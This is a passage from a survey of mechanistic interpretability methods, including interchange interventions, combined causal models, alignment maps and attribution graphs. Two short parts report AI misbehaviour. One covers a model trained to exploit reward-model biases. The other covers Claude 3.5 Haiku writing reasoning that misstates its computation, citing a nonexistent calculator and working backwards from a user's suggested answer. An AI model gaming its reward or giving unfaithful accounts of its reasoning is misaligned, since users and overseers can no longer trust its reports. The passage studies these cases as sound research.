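Dotsinski and colleagues also noticed that many prompts asked who makes a product whose name contains the answer, such as "Microsoft Office 2007". A model could answer "Microsoft" by copying it from the product's name. This third alternative predicts the same answer as recall.

Later studies cast doubt on the idea of separate heads for recall and copying. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) found that the same component can contribute to both. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), a survey of this research, adds that heads can switch roles when the degree of conflict changes slightly, and that the combined effect of several interventions may not equal the sum of their separate effects. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) studied conflicts between two facts a model has learned, and tentatively suggests that the answer comes from whichever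 circuit the prompt activates most strongly.

### Alternatives that nobody listed

If the network uses an alternative that the researcher did not consider, its output may match none of the predictions, which at least shows that the researcher's account is incomplete. In the small models studied in *Shifting Mechanisms*, between 17% and 32% of outputs matched none of the predictions. Blurred position or a mechanism that nobody has described could explain some of them.

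An unlisted alternative causes a more serious problem when it predicts the same output as a listed one, because the researcher will then credit the wrong mechanism. Copying "Microsoft" from a product name is one example, and the finished answer "pie" would have been another if Gur-Arieh and colleagues had not tested for it. Outputs can also match by chance. With 20 groups, a model that picked a group at random would match any given mechanism's prediction 5% of the time.

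Li and colleagues' procedure can show on which inputs a hypothesis fails, and the pattern of failures may help researchers form a better one. But this procedure also requires researchers to supply a hypothesis first. To find alternatives that nobody has proposed, they need methods that start from the network's activity on single inputs.

### States the network does not reach by itself

Like ablation, a patch can put the network into a state that no input would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show how easily this happens in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose a network's natural activations for some class fill a circle of radius r. Combining the horizontal coordinate of one point on the edge with the vertical coordinate of another can produce a point r√2 from the centre, outside the circle. The researchers also measured such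 departures in real networks under three common intervention methods.

Some departures are harmless because they don't affect later layers, but others activate parts of the network that are normally inactive. Grant and colleagues constructed a small network in which inputs of class A activate one of two units and inputs of class B activate neither. Adding the average difference between the classes to a class B activation changes the output to A. The experiment would appear to confirm the hypothesis, even though for one of the two class B inputs the change happens entirely through a third unit that no natural input activates.

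Gur-Arieh and colleagues copied the last token's whole vector, so the vector itself was natural, but its combination with the base prompt was not. No ordinary prompt produces signals for the second place, for Ann and for pie when these belong to three different groups. The network may weigh conflicting signals differently from signals that agree.

Some of their evidence avoids this problem because it comes from prompts on which the signals agree. They blocked attention between particular tokens and measured the model's accuracy, which was 98% without blocking. On questions that call for the reflexive mechanism, attention has to carry the pointer from the word's earlier mention in the list to the word in the question. Blocking this step in layers 8 to 12 lowered accuracy to 6%. The lexical mechanism doesn't need this step because it starts from the word in the question. On questions where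 it can operate, accuracy was still 90% when they blocked attention from the word in the question to every item in the list.

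## Explanations that assign different inputs to different algorithms

Suppose researchers test a hypothesis about a network by swapping activations between many pairs of inputs, and the output matches the hypothesis's prediction 70% of the time. The hypothesis could be exactly right for most inputs and wrong for the rest, which the network probably handles in some other way. It could also be slightly wrong for every input. Giving different inputs different explanations would help only in the first case.

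The 70% here is the *interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA) mentioned earlier. For a network L, a causal model H with an intermediate variable X, and a set D of pairs of base and source inputs (b, s),

IIA = (1/|D|) · Σ 1{L(b, with the activation for X from s) = H(b, with X from s)}.

Each test involves two inputs, so we can learn more from which pairs fail than from the average pass rate. A pair passes if the swaps in both directions give the predicted outputs. If the hypothesis is right for 837 of 1,000 inputs, and every pair containing any of the other 163 fails, 70% of pairs pass. If the failures are instead scattered at random over the pairs, 70% can still pass, but the largest set of inputs in which every pair passes will have only about 26 members rather than 837.

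### The largest set on which a hypothesis holds

Early work looked for such sets directly. In *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) studied a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, built on Google's early language model BERT. On subsets of the data, the model behaved under swaps like their proposed algorithm.

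A year later, Geiger and colleagues turned the search into a graph problem in which each input is a point, and a line joins two inputs if the swaps in both directions pass. A *clique* is a set of points all joined to one another, so the hypothesis holds exactly on the inputs in a clique. They ran all million ordered swaps among 1,000 examples of a harder sentence task and recorded the largest clique for each variable of their algorithm. The cliques were much larger in a BERT model, which was 88% accurate on the task, than in an older kind of network that was 46% accurate.

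Each clique also had to include at least one swap for which the algorithm predicts a changed output. A swap predicted to leave the output unchanged will pass even when the patched activation plays no part in the computation.

A clique is a strict standard because two inputs can't belong to the same clique if even one swap between them fails. A clique also doesn't show what the network does on inputs outside it.

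### Combining causal models

*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger, 2025) relaxes the standard and assigns the remaining inputs to other hypotheses. It starts with several causal models that have the same inputs and outputs but different intermediate variables, and divides the inputs into groups Δ₁, …, Δₖ. The *combined causal model* runs model j on the inputs in Δⱼ and sets the other models' variables to a null value, ∅. This is a disjunctive explanation in which the input determines which alternative applies.

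Their example is a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. The combined model adds x and y first if x is at most 3, adds y and z first if x is between 4 and 6, and adds all three at once if x is larger. The partial results are P_XY, P_YZ and P_XYZ:

| Input (x, y, z) | P_XY | P_YZ | P_XYZ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 5, 4) | 7 | ∅ | ∅ | 7 + 4 = 11 |
| (5, 5, 4) | ∅ | 9 | ∅ | 5 + 9 = 14 |
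| (8, 5, 4) | ∅ | ∅ | 17 | 17 |

The model that adds all three numbers at once is the *trivial model*. It specifies no intermediate steps, so it fits any network that gets the sums right. A combined model could therefore reach an IIA of 100% by assigning every input to the trivial model, but it would explain nothing. Pîslar and colleagues define the *strength* of a combined model as the share of inputs that it does not assign to the trivial model. Increasing strength can lower faithfulness, because each input moved from the trivial model to a more specific one adds tests that the combined model can fail.

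### Building the groups

Each causal model has an *evaluation graph*, which joins every pair of inputs with an edge of weight 0, ½ or 1. For example, suppose the hypothesis is that the network stores x + y, and the inputs are (4, 2, 8) and (3, 8, 7). Copying the partial sum from the second input into the first should give 11 + 8 = 19, and the reverse swap should give 6 + 7 = 13. The weight is 1 if the network gives both answers, ½ if it gives one, and 0 if it gives neither. The IIA of a group of n inputs is the average weight over its pairs, 2Σw / (n(n − 1)).

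Finding the largest group exactly is computationally hard, so they use a greedy procedure with a minimum accuracy λ:

1. For each causal model, sort the unassigned inputs by how well connected they are in its graph.
2. Go down the list and add an input if the group's average weight stays at λ or above.
3. Give the largest of the resulting groups to its model.
4. Repeat with the inputs that remain. When no model can take any more, the rest go to the trivial model.

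A small example has six inputs, a to f, and two causal models. One model adds x and y first, and the other adds y and z first.

| Pair | Weight for x + y | Weight for y + z |
|---|---|---|
| a–b, a–c, b–c, a–d | 1 each | 0 |
| b–d, c–d | ½ each | 0 |
| d–e, d–f, e–f | 0 | 1 each |
| the other six pairs | 0 | 0 |

With λ = 1, the procedure assigns a, b and c to the x + y model. It rejects d because adding it would lower the average to 5/6 (0.83), and e and f would lower the average further. It assigns d, e and f to the y + z model. Each model covers half the inputs and together they cover all of them, although their IIAs over all 15 pairs are only 0.33 and 0.20.

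With λ = 0.8, the x + y model's group can also include d. That group is now the larger one, so it is assigned first. The x + y model gets a, b, c and d, and the y + z model gets e and f. The combination still covers every input, but d has moved from the y + z model to the x + y model, even though it passes every swap with e and f under the y + z model and fails two of its six swaps with a, b and c under the x + y model. The conclusion about which computation the network used on d therefore depends on λ.

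### Adding three numbers in GPT-2 small

Pîslar and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small until it could add any three numbers from 1 to 10 without error, which gives 1,000 possible inputs. Their hypotheses describe how much of the addition the network has done by a given layer. It may still hold a number separately (X, Y or Z), have added two of the numbers (X + Y, Y + Z or X + Z), or have the full sum.

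To find where the network might store each quantity, they used *distributed alignment search*. This method doesn't assume that a variable has its own neurons. It trains a set of perpendicular directions, the columns of a matrix R, and swaps only the part of the activation that lies along them:

h_new = h_base + RRᵀ(h_source − h_base).

Training adjusts R so that the network's output after a swap matches the causal model's as often as possible. In the main experiment, R had 256 directions in the residual stream, which has 4,608 dimensions over a six-token prompt.

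Up to layer 4, the swaps worked for each separate number, so the addition had not yet begun. By layer 11, they worked only for the full sum. In between, every hypothesis except the trivial one was partly accurate. Of the three partial-sum hypotheses, X + Y was the most accurate, probably because GPT-2 can attend to X while it processes Y but not to Z, which comes later.

They then divided up the inputs at layer 7. For high values of λ, combinations of models covered more inputs than their members did alone. For example, combining Z with Y + Z covered more than either model alone, and combining all the models covered the most. At λ = 0.8, single and combined models covered equally many inputs.

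### Boolean logic in GPT-2 small

The other task is to evaluate expressions of the form OP₁(OP₂(X) B OP₃(Y)). X and Y are true or false, B is AND or OR, and each OP either negates its argument or leaves it unchanged. These six two-way choices give 64 inputs, and the fine-tuned network answered all of them correctly.

One natural way to do the task is to evaluate the inside of the brackets and then apply OP₁. The other is to use De Morgan's laws to move the outer negation inwards, which turns NOT(NOT X AND Y) into X OR NOT Y. Pîslar and colleagues wrote a causal model for each intermediate quantity in the two methods and examined layer 10, where the models' scores began to differ.

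With λ = 1, combining OP₂ with the De Morgan quantity V = OP₁(OP₂(X)) covered 88% of the inputs, while each alone covered less than 50%. Combining X or OP₂ with X′ = OP₂(X) covered 75%, compared with 50% or less for the single models. At λ = 0.8, each model covered every input by itself, so someone who accepts 80% accuracy would have no reason to think that the network treats different inputs differently.

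### What the groups show

Pîslar and colleagues conclude from the middling scores for addition that a layer represents different quantities for different inputs. The average scores alone can't establish this, since an imprecise representation of one quantity on every input could also produce them. The groups are better evidence, but their high accuracy is partly a result of selection, because the procedure chooses inputs that passed and then scores them on the same swaps. Random failures would still be unlikely to produce large groups with perfect accuracy, as the figure of 26 inputs out of 1,000 suggests. A fairer test would form the groups from half the swaps and score them on the other half.

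Training R may also reuse swaps. For the logic task it used 4,096 examples, the number of ordered pairs that 64 inputs can make. If the researchers drew the examples at random, about 63% of all possible swaps appeared in training.

Swaps that should change nothing are a bigger problem for the logic results. A patch to OP₂ that has no effect on the network would still pass about 75% of swaps, because the causal model predicts a changed answer only if the two inputs differ in OP₂ (half the time) and negating X then matters to the answer (also half the time). The patch would pass every swap among the 32 inputs that share the same OP₂, so it could cover half the inputs with perfect accuracy.

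Adding a useless patch to X′ could raise coverage further, because it would add the 16 remaining inputs on which X′ has the same value, for a total of 48 out of 64, or 75%. That equals the reported coverage for the combinations with X′. Only the 88% for OP₂ with V is higher than useless patches could reach. The risk is much smaller in the addition task, where a useless patch to X + Y would pass only 6.7% of swaps and could cover at most a tenth of the inputs. In 2021, Geiger and colleagues required at least one swap that should change the output. This guards against the extreme case, but counting only such swaps would be a stronger safeguard.

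The procedure also never tests swaps between groups, although a combined model makes predictions about them. If the network adds y and z first on some input, patching P_XY into that run should not change the answer. If the answer does change, the network was using x + y on an input assigned to the other group. With two groups of equal size, the procedure skips half of all possible swaps.

Even when the evidence strongly supports dividing the inputs into groups, the network may not use a different algorithm for each group. A network that adds Y and Z can hold Z before the addition and Y + Z after it. If layer 7 holds Z separately on some inputs and Y + Z on others, the network may be running one algorithm that has got further on some inputs than on others. Pîslar and colleagues themselves describe their groups as different computational states. Similarly, OP₂ and V can be an earlier and a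 later stage of the De Morgan method.

### Looking for a rule behind the groups

In the addition example, the groups followed a rule about the size of x, but the greedy procedure only returns lists of inputs. If no rule predicts an input's group, the lists can't be used to place a new input, and the grouping may be an accident of the search. Pîslar and colleagues used every possible input of two tiny tasks, so they had no new inputs to test a rule on.

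Li and colleagues address both this gap and the missing swaps between groups. They divide the inputs into those on which a hypothesis holds and the rest, and measure the IIA within and between these groups. They then train a classifier to predict which group an unseen input belongs to.

One of their tests uses GPT-2 small, fine-tuned to evaluate (o₁ AND o₂) OR o₃, where each o is a comparison between two tokens. They began with the crude hypothesis that a certain location in layer 7 holds the final answer, and this hypothesis had an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of about 78%. The inputs split into two groups, with high IIA for pairs from the same group and low IIA for pairs from different groups. "o₁ AND o₂" was true in one group and false in the other. The location appeared to hold only o₃, which equals the final answer whenever "o₁ AND o₂" is false.

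A calculation supports this reading. Suppose that each o is true half the time, independently of the others, and that the location holds only o₃. The crude hypothesis then passes every swap within either group and half of the swaps between them, or 81% of all swaps, which is close to the 78% that Li and colleagues measured. Here the partial score did come from two cleanly separated groups of inputs, but the network was doing the same computation on both, and the hypothesis had left out a variable. After adding "o₁ AND o₂" as a variable and repeating the procedure, Li and colleagues recovered the whole formula one step at a time.

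They conclude that the network computes (o₁ AND o₂) OR o₃ rather than the equivalent (o₁ OR o₃) AND (o₂ OR o₃). Searching the network for "o₁ OR o₃" and "o₂ OR o₃" and finding neither would be more direct evidence against the second formula.

On the entity-retrieval task, the split between the ends and the middle of the list also worked fairly well as a rule for new inputs, with an IIA of 90% at the ends. A classifier that used the network's activations, broken down into features by a sparse autoencoder, reached 98%. The position rule is therefore a good summary, but the activations contain more information about where the hypothesis holds.

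Li and colleagues' third case shows again why swaps within a group can mislead. They looked for a part of Llama-3.1-8B's activations that represents the language spoken in a city. The hypothesis had an overall IIA of 14.3%, but about 98% when both cities were English-speaking or both were Spanish-speaking. Swapping the language of one English-speaking city for that of another should change nothing, so these high scores are weak evidence for the hypothesis. Swaps between languages mostly failed, and they rightly concluded that the hypothesis was poor.

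### How many explanations pass

All these methods start from a list of candidate algorithms and conclude that the network uses whichever one passes the tests. This would be risky if many incompatible algorithms could pass the same tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked how often this happens in networks small enough to search exhaustively.

Their main example computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and has two hidden layers of three neurons. They searched it in two ways:

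- Starting from circuits, they tried every subnetwork and found 85 that compute XOR perfectly alone. They then looked for ways to read each neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, consistently with its activations. On average, each circuit had 535.8 such readings, for a total of 45,543.
- Starting from algorithms, they took two formulas for XOR and searched for neurons that could hold the intermediate steps. They found 159 placements with an IIA of 100%, including some for each formula.

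Most of these explanations are incompatible by the paper's definition, under which two explanations are incompatible if they propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different neurons. The number of different algorithms is therefore much smaller than 45,543. For someone asking which alternative a network used, the fact that both formulas passed matters more than the fact that one algorithm fits several sets of neurons.

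The problem was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect placements rose from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks with no valid explanation. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one circuit reading. Keeping only the simplest explanations still did not narrow them to one.

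XOR may be an unusually bad case, because it has only four input combinations, apart from the noise that the researchers added, and four tests can't rule out many explanations. Consistent with this, the number of explanations fell when a network had to learn several logic gates at once, though only up to four gates. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. But those layers receive just three numbers, so we can't infer from this result how common the problem is in language models.

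### Maps that do part of the computation

Wrong algorithms can also pass because researchers are free to choose how they translate activations into variables. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a small system that one can divide into variables in two ways. It has four inputs, each 0 or 1. A two-step causal model checks whether the first two inputs are equal (B₁) and whether the last two are equal (B₂), then outputs 1 if B₁ = B₂.

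The system itself computes the answer in one step. Its variable D₂ gets the final answer from all four inputs, and the output copies D₂. Another variable, D₁, records whether the first two inputs are equal, but nothing uses it. If we define B₁ as D₁, and B₂ as 1 when D₁ = D₂ and 0 otherwise, the system passes every test of the two-step model. For example, if D₁ = 1 and D₂ = 0, then B₂ = 0 and the output is 0. Setting B₂ to 1 means changing D₂ to match D₁, so the output becomes 1, as the two-step model predicts. But the final comparison between B₁ and B₂ happens in the translation between the two sets of variables, because the value to write into D₂ depends on both B₂ and D₁.

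An *alignment map* is an invertible function that translates a layer's activations into new coordinates, where researchers make the swap before translating back. Distributed alignment search allows only rotations. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under conditions they consider reasonable, any algorithm for a task can be perfectly aligned with any network that solves it if any map is allowed. The main conditions are that different inputs always produce different activations, and that at every layer, each possible output can be produced by some activation. Each activation then identifies its input, so an unrestricted map can make every swap yield an activation that produces the output the algorithm requires.

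They also trained flexible maps in practice. On a version of the equality task above, their most complex map had an IIA of over 80% on a randomly initialised network, which had learned nothing. They then tested Pythia language models on the Mary-and-John task, with an algorithm that determines the order of the names and uses it to pick the answer. IIA was close to 100% on untrained models of every size. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but with a complex enough map, the algorithm appeared to be present from the start.

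### Restricting the maps

The obvious reply is to allow only simple maps, but there is growing evidence that networks encode some information non-linearly, which a simple map would miss. With linear maps, the IIA on Pythia rose roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task, as we would expect if the test measured something real. The results of Pîslar and colleagues also come from rotations, so the proof doesn't apply to them directly. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex a map should be, and recommend linear maps when there is independent reason to think the network encodes the feature linearly.

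Sutter, Yao and colleagues have since shown in *Parasite Features* (2026) that linear maps can also create a false match. Suppose the activations have two directions. The position along the first, u, differs between two kinds of input but doesn't affect the output on the task, while the position along the second, s, does affect it. The base input has (u, s) = (−1, 0), the source input has (1, 0), and the output changes once s reaches 1. A rotation by 45 degrees gives the new coordinates p = (u + s)/√2 and q = (u − s)/√2. Replacing the base input's p with the source input's p while keeping q moves the base activation to (0, 1), which changes the output. Swapping in the rotated coordinates has converted a difference in u into a change in s, which makes it look as though the network uses the difference in u.

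They used this to "find" a rule in Pythia-1B by which a masculine subject takes a singular verb and a feminine subject a plural one. No competent model of English follows such a rule, and nobody would propose it, so their other example is more worrying. In 27 + 64 = 91, the units add up to 11 and carry a one. If a network has a variable for the carry, replacing its value with the one from 18 + 11, where nothing carries, should change the answer to 81. Rotations could not reliably produce this change in Llama-3.1-8B, but a map that could also stretch two of the rotated dimensions did.

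The researchers then removed those two dimensions from the model. Its accuracy on two-digit sums fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the model barely relied on the supposed carry variable. They acknowledge that a backup mechanism might have hidden part of the damage. But they could also link the same carry signal to changes in the answer other than 10, which no sensible method of addition would produce.

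### Asking for more than matching outputs

Researchers can also require an explanation to pass several kinds of test. One is to remove the proposed variable, which exposed the false match for the carry. Another is to try the map on new examples. When Sutter and colleagues tested their flexible maps on names that had not appeared in training, IIA was low, which suggests that the maps had memorised the training names. Geiger, Harding and Icard likewise argue that the question of which maps to allow is best approached through generalisation and prediction. However, testing on new examples doesn't reveal every false match, since the one for the carry also held up on sums outside the training set.

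Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, point out that IIA compares outputs and doesn't directly check whether the intermediate states agree. They propose four checks for every step of an explanation, using one function that translates activations into the explanation's variables and another that translates back:

- Running the explanation from the input up to this step gives the same variables as translating the network's activations.
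- This step alone does so too, starting from the network's own previous state.
- Replacing everything in the network up to this step with the explanation's result leaves the output unchanged.
- Replacing only this step leaves the output unchanged.

Researchers can estimate how often each check fails on a test set. Checking single steps isn't enough, because errors can accumulate. If each of five steps is wrong on a separate 5% of inputs, the whole explanation is wrong on 25%.

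Palumbo and colleagues regard the checks as necessary but possibly not sufficient. The example with D₁ and D₂ shows why, because the two-step explanation passes all four checks without error when it uses the translation functions defined there. Extra criteria therefore work best together with limits on the translation.

### Accepting more than one explanation

Méloux and colleagues also consider dropping the requirement that there be a single explanation. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which posit different basic quantities but make the same predictions. Likewise, an explanation of a network might be good enough if it helps people predict or control what the network does. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) also assumes that there can be more than one valid map between a network and a simpler causal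 model.

How much this matters depends on how the explanations differ. If they place the same algorithm in different neurons, they still agree on which algorithm the network used. If they propose different algorithms, researchers can look for a swap for which they predict different outputs, as with the three-number sums. If no such swap exists, either explanation can be used to predict outputs, but researchers can't tell which algorithm produced a particular answer unless another kind of evidence favours one of them.

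## Tracing single inputs and grouping them by the computation used

The tests described so far start from a proposed algorithm or from components that a researcher already suspects are involved. A researcher who has neither can trace how the network reaches its output on individual inputs, then look for inputs with similar traces. This takes more work than averaging over a dataset, but averages can be identical for networks that work in different ways.

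Suppose that, in each of two networks, ablating A and B together lowers the logit difference by 4 on each of 100 inputs. In network 1, the drop comes entirely from A on half the inputs and entirely from B on the other half. In network 2, A and B each account for half of the drop on every input.

| Fall in the logit difference | Network 1, first 50 inputs | Network 1, other 50 | Network 1, mean | Network 2, every input |
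|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablate A | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Ablate B | 0 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Ablate both | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The two networks have the same mean in every row, but their individual results differ. The effect of ablating A has a standard deviation of 2 in network 1 and 0 in network 2.

Averages also hide rare alternatives. If ablating a component lowers the logit difference by 4, but only on 5% of inputs, its mean effect is 0.2. A component that contributes 0.3 on every input ranks above it, so a small circuit may leave out the rare one. Rai and colleagues warn that a search over a whole dataset may recover only part of a mechanism that few examples use. A better ranking doesn't solve this, since even *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) learns only one order of components for the whole dataset.

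*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) gives an early example of two computations behind one behaviour. Pythia-70M continues sequences both by counting on and by copying. A circuit for the whole behaviour has to contain both, so we can't tell from it how much each contributed to a particular sequence.

### Drawing a graph for one prompt

*Attribution* estimates how much each component contributed to the output on one input. An *attribution graph* also does this for the intermediate steps, so a researcher can follow a path from the words of the prompt to the answer. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues developed the method at the AI company Anthropic and describe it in *Circuit Tracing* (2025).

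The first step is to build a *replacement model*. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so Ameisen and colleagues train a substitute for the MLPs that consists of *features*. Only a few features are active on any token, and many respond to something recognisable, such as the word "digital". Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Training minimises

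Σ ‖ŷ_ℓ − y_ℓ‖² + a penalty for active features,

where y_ℓ is the real MLP output in layer ℓ and ŷ_ℓ is the features' combined output. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

The substitute isn't accurate enough to use by itself. For an 18-layer test model, its most likely next token matched the original's on only 50% of prompts, in a set that left out easy predictions. The researchers therefore correct it for each prompt by adding an error term for whatever the features fail to reproduce, and by holding the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values from the original run. The corrected version gives exactly the original output on that prompt, but may compute it through different steps.

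The graph's nodes are the active features, the prompt's tokens, the error terms and the likeliest output tokens. With attention and normalisation fixed, one feature's direct effect on another is a simple product. The arrow from feature s to feature t has the weight

A(s → t) = a_s · w(s → t),

where a_s is the activation of s and w(s → t) is the strength of the connection. If s has an activation of 3 and the connection has a strength of 0.5, then s adds 1.5 to the input of t. All the arrows into t add up to its total input, so each arrow is a share of a sum.

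Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the next step is pruning. The researchers ignore the arrows' signs, rescale the arrows into each node so that they sum to 1, and put them in a matrix M. The strength of a path is the product of its arrows. Two arrows of 0.5 and 0.4 make a path of strength 0.2, for example. The total influence of each node on every other, over paths of all lengths, is

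M + M² + M³ + … = (I − M)⁻¹ − I.

The next step is to drop nodes with little influence on the output. The standard settings remove about 90% of the nodes and lose about 20% of the explained behaviour. A researcher then groups the remaining features with similar roles by hand.

The last step is to test the graph against the original model. The researcher suppresses a group of features, usually by setting them to a negative multiple of their normal activation, and checks whether the other groups and the output change as the graph predicts. Across pairs of features, the first feature's influence on the second in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the first.

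Reversing a feature's sign is a stronger intervention than ablating it. If a feature adds 1 to a logit, ablating it lowers the logit by 1, but reversing its sign lowers the logit by 2. An answer that changes under sign reversal might have stayed the same if the features had only been ablated.

### From Dallas to Austin by two routes

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model might first identify the state as Texas and then retrieve its capital, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

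The graph contained both a two-step route and a direct one. On the two-step route, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". The Dallas features also had direct positive connections to the Austin features.

The evidence for the two-step route is good. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features for naming a capital, and the model then named other state capitals. When the researchers left Dallas in the prompt but replaced the Texas features, the middle step, with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

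The evidence for the shortcut comes mainly from the graph. Suppressing the Dallas features doesn't test the shortcut separately, because both routes start with those features. The replacement model also tends to shorten paths, since a feature can write directly to much later layers. In one comparison, the average path had 2.3 steps with these features and 3.7 with features limited to a single layer. A direct arrow from Dallas to Austin may therefore stand for several steps in the original model. Testing whether the shortcut is enough by itself would require blocking the Texas features and checking whether the model still answers "Austin".

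Lindsey and colleagues found parallel routes in almost every prompt they examined, but these routes are often not alternatives. For 36 + 59, one route in Claude 3.5 Haiku estimates that the sum is near 92, while another computes that the sum ends in 5 because the numbers end in 6 and 9. The model needs both routes to get 95. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, so only the last digit changed. The model's explanation of how it got 95 was the school method of carrying the one, which the graph did not contain.

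In another example, researchers trained a model to exploit known biases in a *reward model*, the system that scores a model's answers during training. One bias was that the reward model scored recipes higher if they contained chocolate. When asked in one word for the best ingredient for soup, the trained model answered "Chocolate". Features representing the biases contributed a little to this answer, but ordinary recipe features contributed more, apparently because training had also tied chocolate directly to recipes. Suppressing the bias features still changed the answer to "vegetables", so a researcher who ran only that experiment could easily mistake them for the main cause.

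### Similar reasoning on paper, different computation inside

Language models can write out their reasoning before they answer, but the written steps need not match the computation that produced them. Lindsey and colleagues traced three cases in which Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote out a calculation:

- For the square root of 0.64, the graph showed the model computing the square root of 64, as its written reasoning implied.
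- For the cosine of 23,423, the written reasoning mentioned a calculator, which the model did not have. The graph showed no sign of a calculation, and the number looked like a guess.
- In the third case, the model needed the same cosine, but the user had suggested a final answer of 4. The next written step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so the model worked backwards, divided 4 by 5 and wrote 0.8 as the cosine.

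The third case has the best support. Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or division by 5 moved the model away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the written reasoning changed to arrive at the new one, whereas changing the suggestion in the square root problem did not affect the final answer. This comparison requires no access to the model's internals, but the graph shows how the suggestion entered the calculation.

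The second case is less certain because the graph might have missed a calculation. The researchers also chose all three prompts with a clear idea of what they would find, so the cases don't show how well the method works when nobody knows where to look.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter. Even the successful graphs explain only a small part of what the model does on the prompt. One layer after a change, the effects in the replacement model were similar to those in the original model (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew with every further layer.

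The method's most serious gap for separating alternatives is that it takes attention patterns from the original run without explaining them. In the cosine example, the graph shows what the model did with the user's suggestion but not why it attended to it. The switch that Franco and colleagues found in GPT-2 small would also be hard to see, because the two groups of prompts differ in the signals that determine where a late head attends. Their tracing method analyses those signals and needs only one run of the model per prompt, which makes it a useful complement.

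A graph also contains only what was active, so it can't show an inactive backup or why a computation that should have started did not.

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a library that draws attribution graphs for popular open-weights models, so other researchers can now test the method themselves. Neuronpedia, the website that hosts the interactive graphs, has published replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind. But a practised researcher still needs an hour or two to read each graph, so analysing a dataset of a thousand prompts requires a more automatic method.

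### Grouping inputs by their attributions

Rai and colleagues sort the examples before looking for circuits. When they searched a mixture of addition and box puzzles, they found only one circuit because the search averaged scores across unlike examples. Averaging within a group avoids this problem if the network uses the same computation on every example in the group.

They call the general approach Data-driven Circuit Discovery and test one version of it:

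1. Score every connection on every example. GPT-2 small has roughly 10,000 connections and Llama-3.1-8B about a million.
2. For each example, mark the smallest set of connections that accounts for 99% of the total score, and ignore the rest.
3. Compress each example's list of marks to 20 numbers with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the examples differ most.
4. Sort the examples into groups with k-means, which puts each example in the group whose average is nearest.
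5. Run an ordinary circuit search on each group.

Step 2 records which connections matter but not how much. If one input depends 80% on A and 20% on B, and another depends on them in the reverse proportions, both get the same marks. The method can therefore separate inputs that use different routes, but it may miss differences in how heavily inputs rely on routes they all use.

The experiments covered GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The four tasks were the Mary-and-John sentences, the box puzzles, addition and continuing a repeated sequence, although only Llama was tested on addition. As a control, Rai and colleagues split each dataset at random into the same number of groups.

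When the data mixed two or more tasks, every group contained examples of only one task. In GPT-2 small, the method found seven groups, four of Mary-and-John sentences and three of repeated sequences. Circuits from one task's groups were nearly useless on nearly all of the other task's examples, whereas circuits from the random groups worked on both. The seven groups don't necessarily correspond to seven mechanisms, because two of them consisted of sentences with letters in place of names, and only one of those two groups' circuits worked best on such sentences.

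Separating variants within a task was harder. The clearest test cases were the seven pairs of variants, out of 136, in which neither variant's circuit had worked on the other. The method put the two variants in different groups in all seven pairs. Between 87% and 100% of examples fell into a group dominated by one variant, compared with 50% for random groups. The circuits separated the variants less well, with different circuits covering different variants clearly in four pairs and less clearly in a fifth. Random groups also produced a boundary between variants in two pairs.

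For the other 129 pairs, the groups were not consistently better than random ones. The researchers had also supplied the number of groups, because the method's own estimate was too high on these smaller datasets. Someone with a new dataset wouldn't know that number. Rai and colleagues present the groups as hypotheses about mechanisms. That seems right, because examples with different wording could have different attributions even if the network processes them the same way.

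Some of the variation looks gradual. One set of box puzzles differed only in which of eight objects the question asked for. In Qwen, the circuit for the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on questions about that object and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Rai and colleagues also measured the *overlap* between circuits, which is the number of connections they share divided by the number in either. It fell steadily from 0.60–0.76 for neighbouring positions to 0.41 for the first and last. This fits a changing mixture of signals, like the one Gur-Arieh and colleagues described, better than a sudden switch.

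### Different circuits for the same computation

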